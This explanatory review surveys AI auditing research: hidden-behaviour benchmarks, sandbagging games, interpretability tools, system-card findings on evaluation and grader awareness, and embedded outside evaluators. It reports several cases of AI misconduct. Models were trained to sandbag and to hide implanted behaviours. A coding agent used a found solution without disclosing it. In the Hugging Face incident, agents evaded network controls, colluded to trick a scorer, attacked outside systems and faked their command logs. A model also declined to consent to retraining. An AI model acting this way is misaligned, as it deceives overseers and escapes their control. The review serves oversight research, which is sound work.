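Researchers have since begun to replace the human teams with investigator agents, which are language models that question the audited model, use whatever tools they have and report their best guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agents keep no memory between runs, so researchers can repeat the same game hundreds of times with different tools.

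### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to compare 12 tools on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B and implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. A milder form of this training used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while a stricter form also penalised confessions.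 Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two forms of secrecy training produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each run it could chat freely with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The investigator tried each tool 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

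| What the agent had | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text; a helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's next message; a helper writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| The target has to start its reply with given words; a helper writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
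| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target model's internals. They make the target produce text in an unusual format, where its secrecy training may not carry over. But they helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the replies. An assurer who has only a public chat window may be unable to use even these tools, because it usually doesn't let users remove the chat format or write the model's opening words.

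The researchers tried five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. The tools' average effect depended on how the target had learned its behaviour and how strictly the researchers had trained it to hide that behaviour.

| Target learned from | Secrecy training | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
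| Conversations | Milder | Almost none; about 34% with or without them |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

The four groups are equal in size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. This average slightly understates how well most of the tools did, because it includes a 13-point loss from honesty steering. The other four tools must have gained about 3 points on average, still far less than the 22.5 points gained by the best black-box tool.

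The black-box result also depends on how the target was trained. Getting the target to continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58.0%, so the rate on the other two groups must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a document. An ordinary model's faults need not come from such documents, so the method may work less well on it. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

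### When a tool finds evidence and the agent misses it

Internal tools made a large difference on some models. One target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's output included concepts about AI governance and criticism of government. Two black-box tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 each. This was a favourable case, because the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one.

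More often, a tool produced relevant evidence but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents may not use a tool, or may use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the opening words of a reply, they often picked words that the target would probably have used anyway.

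A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a better line of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They spotted a model that agreed with users' errors in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but spotted one that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60. Honesty steering made targets report faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads.

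Finally, an agent may have the right evidence but not understand what it means. In one model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found a concept labelled as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

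Human auditors could make all of these mistakes too. An assurer who adds an internal tool to an audit should therefore budget for someone who knows how to use it and continue the ordinary questioning. A more capable agent than Haiku might also close part of the gap.

AuditBench is also limited for assurers because every target has a hidden behaviour and the agent is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. A tool could score well on AuditBench and still produce a long list of false findings in a real audit.

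### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, included innocent models. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were decoys. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

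A blue team of three or four people had to identify the two sandbaggers among five models. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes, but classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

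Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked like a weaker model's genuine errors. Probes were more informative and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. However, the decoys' distracting habits also triggered the probes, so the blue team could not tell which signals to trust.

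The most effective method was fine-tuning each model on a single correct example from the test, which restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An assurer who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may be satisfied with the score after training. But in its summary for general readers, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute argues that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It adds that probes and training both require more access than outside evaluators often get.

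The results for black-box tools look much worse here than in AuditBench, probably because the hidden behaviors were different. Flattery and invented citations are visible in a model's replies once the right prompt brings them out. A sandbagging model's wrong answers are visible too, but an auditor can't tell from them that the model could have done better.

One game with one blue team can't provide reliable error rates. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do it without writing out a plan. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goal might leave more evidence in its written reasoning, or might resist the training that worked here.

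### Tools that change the model

Some of the more favourable results for internal access come from altering the model and observing what it then does. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviours. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, then trained the adapter on all of them until each copy could state what it had learned. An auditor can attach the adapter to other models fine-tuned from the same original.

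With the adapter, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report that this beat every earlier tool, but they give a lower figure for the best earlier tool than AuditBench does, so the size of the lead is unclear. On the two sandbagging models from the UK institute's game, the adapter reported some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Such a report is therefore only about twice as likely when the model is sandbagging, so a single report is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of sandbagging. The adapter also tends to falsely report behaviours from its training, especially when attached to a model that has not been fine-tuned.

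The adapter can reveal part of a problem but not all of it. With the adapter, a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game reported 16 of its 52 hidden behaviours, compared with two without it, but never reported the objective behind them, which was to please its graders.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tuned it on blatant examples but let only a random share $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer of them. The score is

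$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

where $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this restricted training, and $e_1$ is the same measure when all the trainable weights can change.

Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that made the public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it had not run. They found none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. So the method can pick up a behaviour that nobody implanted, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but the auditor has to suspect the behaviour in order to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

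### Finding causes by editing prompts

Auditors often start with a strange behaviour they can already see and want to know what caused it. In the study that found no benefit from three activation-reading tools, Karvonen and colleagues built an automated investigator for this purpose, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
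2. A language model reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Another language model judges how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned Gemma 3 27B's mistakes about a short piece of code. A function called randomNum takes two parameters, max and min, and a call with 10 and 2 returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. When it renamed them "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. The names apparently caused the mistake, because "max" suggests an upper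 limit and the function does not use it as one.

An investigation like this costs $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. It requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies. If a lender's chatbot sometimes quotes the wrong interest rate, an assurer could investigate a hundred of these errors for about $200 in fees. The measured effect of each edit is stronger evidence than the agent's explanation, which can be partly wrong.

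### Why reading activations did not help

CHIVE also produced a large test of activation-reading tools. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims, each stating that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was no more than 15. An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could call one of the tools up to five times but could not run the edit itself.

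The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The agents did respond to what they read. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy rose on the false claims and fell on the true ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

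The main reason is that the connection between the edited feature and the behaviour was almost never stated in the outputs. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction based on the conversation improved the prediction by only 0.001, because they mostly repeated what the agent could already read.

Some clues were misleading. A user asked Gemma about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool mentioned in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred instead to examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one. With these descriptions, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had leaned slightly towards the right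 answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal tools suggest ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. They took four cases in which the original study of natural-language autoencoders had used the tool to explain a behaviour, described each behaviour to older language models, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. In the case where English prompts received Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.5 named the faulty training data within three guesses in six of ten attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all ten. An assurer can therefore ask a language model for likely causes first, then use the internal tool to help choose between them. This works only if someone has already noticed the behaviour and can describe it.

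### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The same experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, using the measured results as the correct answers. Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits. They also improved on planted hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of the cases where it did not.

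The researchers tested whether the models had learned to look inward by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation, did about as well as the trained Qwen models. An assurer should therefore give a model's predictions about itself no more weight than those of a well-informed outsider.

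Training the models to explain themselves in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the causes given in the explanations were specific and confidently stated but often wrong.

### How closely these tests resemble an audit

One objection to auditing games is that implanted behaviours are artificial. Fine-tuning a model on a single behaviour tends to leave an obvious trace, such as activations about a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, so a tool can succeed by picking out whatever seems out of place. With a natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the parameter names in code, so nothing in the activations stands out. The objection is sound, and it mostly weakens the case for internal tools, because it suggests that they would do worse on ordinary models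 than on AuditBench's. It also weakens the case for the best black-box tool, which had most of its successes on models that had learned from documents.

The tools are also young, and newer versions of some work better. Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs on the models that had learned from documents. The original succeeded in about 35% to 39% on the same models, so it failed largely because of its design. The gain may not carry over to the models that learned from conversations, where most tools struggled. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the autoencoders' results on auditing tasks by letting them use several layers and tokens at once, but found that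 longer training could make some of those results worse.

In the prompt-editing test, Karvonen and colleagues still found no uplift from the tools after varying the number of tool calls and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. They suggest that activations may not contain the causal link at all, in which case an auditor would need tools that trace computation through the weights.

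Auditors also don't predict the effect of an edit, because anyone who can send prompts can make the edit and see the result. The test had to bar steering and activation patching because changing the model comes close to running the experiment. The test therefore provides little evidence about methods that intervene on the model, including those that did well on sandbagging.

Auditors most need internal tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without writing anything about it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for its performance on these harder ones. That seems right for claims about causes, so if a tool's output suggests that a model underperformed because it recognised a test, the auditor still has to check this by suppressing the recognition signal.

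## How has internal evidence been used in real assessments, and how fast did it arrive?

The people who train a model for an auditing game know what is wrong with it, but developers preparing a release and investigators of an attack do not. Investigators also have to finish while their findings are still useful. Up to late 2026, the clearest use of evidence from activations was in Anthropic's release assessments. The main outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made no visible use of it, and most of the evaluators who have since agreed to work inside AI companies will also rely mainly on other evidence.

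### Anthropic's release assessments

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and the safety tests it ran. Anthropic's cards have addressed evaluation awareness since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which sometimes told its testers that it suspected a test. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian article that relays The Guardian's reporting, gives a rate of about 13% in automated tests. This figure covers only suspicions the model stated. Anthropic called the model's behavior an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

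Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's measure of voiced suspicion of being tested. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a caveat from the model's system card that further analysis by Anthropic and by outsiders suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

Anthropic looked in Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signals that the model did not put into words. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods in the model's system card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its directions had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Section 4b*, adds that an automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, using directions for deception, evaluation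 awareness, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). This kind of monitoring can produce evidence weeks before a release vote, while the developer can still change the training.

According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model's system card, Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than Mythos Preview, but results from the automated tester Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic apparently trusted the first measure and kept its estimate of the risk from misalignment at "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness. It also notes that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

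Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 combines several tools. The two share the same weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only vetted partners can use Mythos. Analysts ran probes over transcripts to find unusual ones, then used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the activations.

In one transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history. The instructions did not forbid using the solution, and the agent used it without saying so in its final report. The autoencoder's description of one activation referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. In another transcript, the model was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one tool call. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a budget about to run out, although 2.43 million tokens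 remained.

The probe that flagged the coding agent was labeled "feeling bored", which has little to do with copying a solution. Probes used this way seem better at picking out transcripts for people to read than at identifying what is wrong with them.

The descriptions can also make a transcript look worse than it is. When an investigator asked whether Mythos 5 would consent to retraining, the model calmly declined and disavowed sabotage, but the descriptions of that passage mentioned "weighing sabotage". Anthropic advises against reading this as the model's real attitude, because the tool produces made-up details and the whole conversation was about autonomy and retraining. The model's behaviour showed no serious resistance.

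### A closer study of grader awareness

Anthropic went further with grader awareness, the model's recognition during training that something will score its work. Such a model might learn good habits that it shows only when it expects a score. The analysts examined transcripts from coding exercises used in training:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's text in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activations.
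2. Claude judged whether the descriptions mentioned a grader. It then looked at the surrounding text to decide whether the model had left this awareness out of its writing, and whether it was only noting the grader or trying to exploit it.
3. The analysts compared the result with a probe that did not use the autoencoder.
4. They suppressed the signal and watched for changes in behaviour.

For the probe, they took the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and subtracted it from the activation at the end of a similar sentence which added that the code would be graded. The difference is a direction $v$. The score for any other activation $h$ is

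$$\text{score} = \frac{(h-\bar{h}) \cdot v}{\|h-\bar{h}\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score near 1 means that $h$ differs from the average in the same way as the sentence about grading differs from the plain one.

Grader awareness was common in the exercises Anthropic had already classed as easy to exploit, and it grew as training went on. The probe's scores were also higher on the transcripts the autoencoder had picked out. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Sparse autoencoders could not measure grader awareness, perhaps because they had no direction for such a complex concept.

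Suppressing the signal made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. It also lowered the model's training reward but had little effect on its solutions. The analysts included a control direction made from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

Grader awareness explains only part of the difference between training and real use. When the analysts rewrote training prompts to look more like real ones, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. The analysts also steered only away from grader awareness. Steering towards it would have tested more directly whether it encourages exploitative behaviour.

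The findings seem to have had little effect on the release. Anthropic studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low. Anthropic released the model in two forms because of its abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The internal evidence mainly helped Anthropic, and readers of the card, judge how far to trust the behavioural tests.

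Other developers have used internals differently. Google uses probes on Gemini to screen requests after release, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's monitorability using the model's reasoning, actions and outputs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models when agents got around the controls that blocked their internet access, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

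| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent sets up an unauthorised message board |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over several days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 15–16 August | Outside investigators return to OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

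The investigators were two people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned for two days, but gaps in the data led to further visits (METR, 2026). Their report appeared 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

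OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) describes what the team found. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a secret string. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the string for any task, but reasoned that the automatic scorer might disqualify them for cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

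These conclusions come from transcripts, messages and written reasoning, and some are better supported than others. The messages establish that the agents coordinated. Conclusions about their motives depend on what the agents wrote about themselves, which may be incomplete. The reassuring conclusion, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, is the weakest because it depends largely on not finding such a motive in the reasoning.

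The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In more than 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had actually run another. All the cases the team found were obvious tests of the trick, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice. Agents edited some activity logs too, but the team saw no successful changes to the source of the transcripts.

Activations might have helped here. With the main model's weights, investigators could have replayed the transcripts and looked for signs of deception at points where the reasoning did not mention any. They could also have changed one condition at a time to find what triggered the behaviour. But they could not send prompts to the model behind most of the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Containing a dangerous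 model this way is sensible, but investigators need a secure way to run it again.

The team had so much to read in so few days that it relied heavily on AI agents. It used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, and accepted no payment. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. In one case, an agent in the incident used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan. The team found no specific evidence that either analysis agent played down the deception on purpose. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the team admitting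 that such agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the questions for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and could redact the answers. One argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Wijk and colleagues partly answer this by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The report's narrow scope is a bigger problem. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The team was also not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of how they came to behave that way.

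METR wants future investigations to cover that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it calls on companies to log incidents systematically and trace the most serious ones to conditions in training and use, ideally with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it.

### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

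In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute noted that probes and extra training often required more access than outside evaluators had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Other reviews relied mainly on documents. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of its risk report.

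Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and models may recognise the tests. The Hugging Face attack supports the first reason, since a test of the next public model would not have covered the internal prototype behind the attack.

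In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Several companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on independent scrutiny, and the first agreements followed within weeks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the first tier examine narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. Only METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

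OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four partners. The table compares three of these partners' agreements with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Main question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How risky are the models and the company's practices? | Internal systems roughly on a par with those of the company's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; the company can require redactions in narrow categories |
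| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to subvert their developer's control? | Relevant code, data and training results; queries to intermediate versions; approved staff only | Two reports; the company can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are the company's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts; safety documents | Nothing about internal-only models; the company can request redactions |
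| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do internals reveal about problems in training? | Embedded researchers analyse internals with Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the main audience is the company's researchers |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Zvi quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run.

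Of the OpenAI projects, only Goodfire's has the announced purpose of analysing model internals, and Zvi thinks it looks like contract work. The others mostly get gray-box and outside-the-box access: training records, raw reasoning, documents and some conversations with staff. This is much better than testing a finished model, but it won't by itself let outsiders check claims based on activations. METR may be better placed at Anthropic, if the internal systems it can use include the tools used for the system cards.

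### Disputes over access, publication and money

Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because published findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later gave up any veto over METR's findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

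OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation because such a model drove the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may see results that the public can't.

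Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to describe such limits essential. This right should help readers distinguish a finding of no problems from a question that nobody could investigate.

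Contact between outside evaluators and company staff is contentious. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

A month later, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group. She objected that evaluators could talk only to approved employees and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

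Money can also weaken independence. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's conditions rule out evaluators who depend on it financially, but a firm as large as Accenture may meet that condition and still be reluctant to upset a business partner.

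### How secure access works

Most of these arrangements keep sensitive material on the company's premises or equipment. METR's team at Anthropic uses company computers and office space, and Transluce will work on OpenAI's devices.

In such an environment, an evaluator could write a script that trains a probe, and a company engineer could check that the script doesn't copy any weights. The script would then run on a machine without internet access. Only the probe's error rates would leave the building, after a second check. The evaluator would still have to trust that the company loaded the right model.

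In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a way to match protection to risk. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project.

Their matrix sets six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

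- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

Each combination gets a severity rating, which helps the parties choose technical, procedural or contractual protections. The proposal also assigns responsibility for each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators who run code on the weights need strict controls against theft, but those who only send queries do not, because they cannot copy the weights directly. Evaluators who run code also need accounts that expire on the last day of the evaluation.

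Hurel and colleagues also want common names for the levels of access, shared standards and regular revision as threats change. Common names would help buyers, because the meaning of "employee-like access" currently depends on the contract. The proposal covers closed models and private evaluators, not regulators or public models.

It also relies on familiar security principles such as "least privilege", under which people get only the access their task requires. This works well when an evaluator is checking a stated claim, but it is awkward for an open-ended investigation, because the evaluator may discover what they need only after starting. The Hugging Face team had to return for more data for much the same reason.

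### Speed, independence and repetition

| Assessment | When outsiders got the findings | Who controlled it | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 system card | With the release | Anthropic, with Claude as a judge | Not without the weights and internal tools; the methods could work on public models |
| METR's early-2026 pilot | About two months after a one-month test period | METR, within the access that four developers granted | Only with the same internal models |
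| Hugging Face investigation | 37 days after OpenAI found its agents probably responsible | METR and Redwood staff, within OpenAI's scope | Only with the transcripts, and without new tests on the main model |
| Transluce pilot | Some time after access ends in about mid-January 2027 | Transluce, with staff that OpenAI approves | In part, because it will publish only on released models |

The developer's own evidence arrived first but was not independent. Outside work took longer, partly because evaluators had to negotiate access and go back for missing data. Apollo's pilot will last four months, slightly longer than the typical 110 days between major releases, so its findings may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced. Conclusions about how the company trains and monitors its models should stay relevant for longer.

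Outsiders cannot rerun any of this work on a closed model, so the nearest substitute for replication is a second evaluator with the same access. Because OpenAI's four partners mostly have different questions to answer, they will examine more topics but seldom check one another's results. OpenAI could ask two of them to investigate the same claim separately, and keep the model version, transcripts and analysis code so that a third could repeat the investigation later.

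## How do readers misjudge internal evidence?

People who depend on an assessment usually have only a written account to judge it by. Research on their mistakes mostly concerns over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, defines this as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Readers can over-rely on an explanation in the same way, and evidence from inside a model may be especially risky because few readers can recognize a weak result.

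### An experiment in which only the evidence changed

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) studied how internal evidence changes an audit report. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor. It read 60 passages from laws and policies on AI and reported on the issues in each, such as who has to do what, citing the evidence it had received. It wrote ten reports per passage, 600 in all. The instructions stayed the same, and only the evidence changed between reports on the same passage.

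Surface evidence was a short list of sentences that a program chose from the passage because they contained words such as "risk" and "compliance". Internal evidence described the activations of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included sparse autoencoder labels, token lists from the logit lens, the effects of steering on the next token, and short written guesses about what the activations meant.

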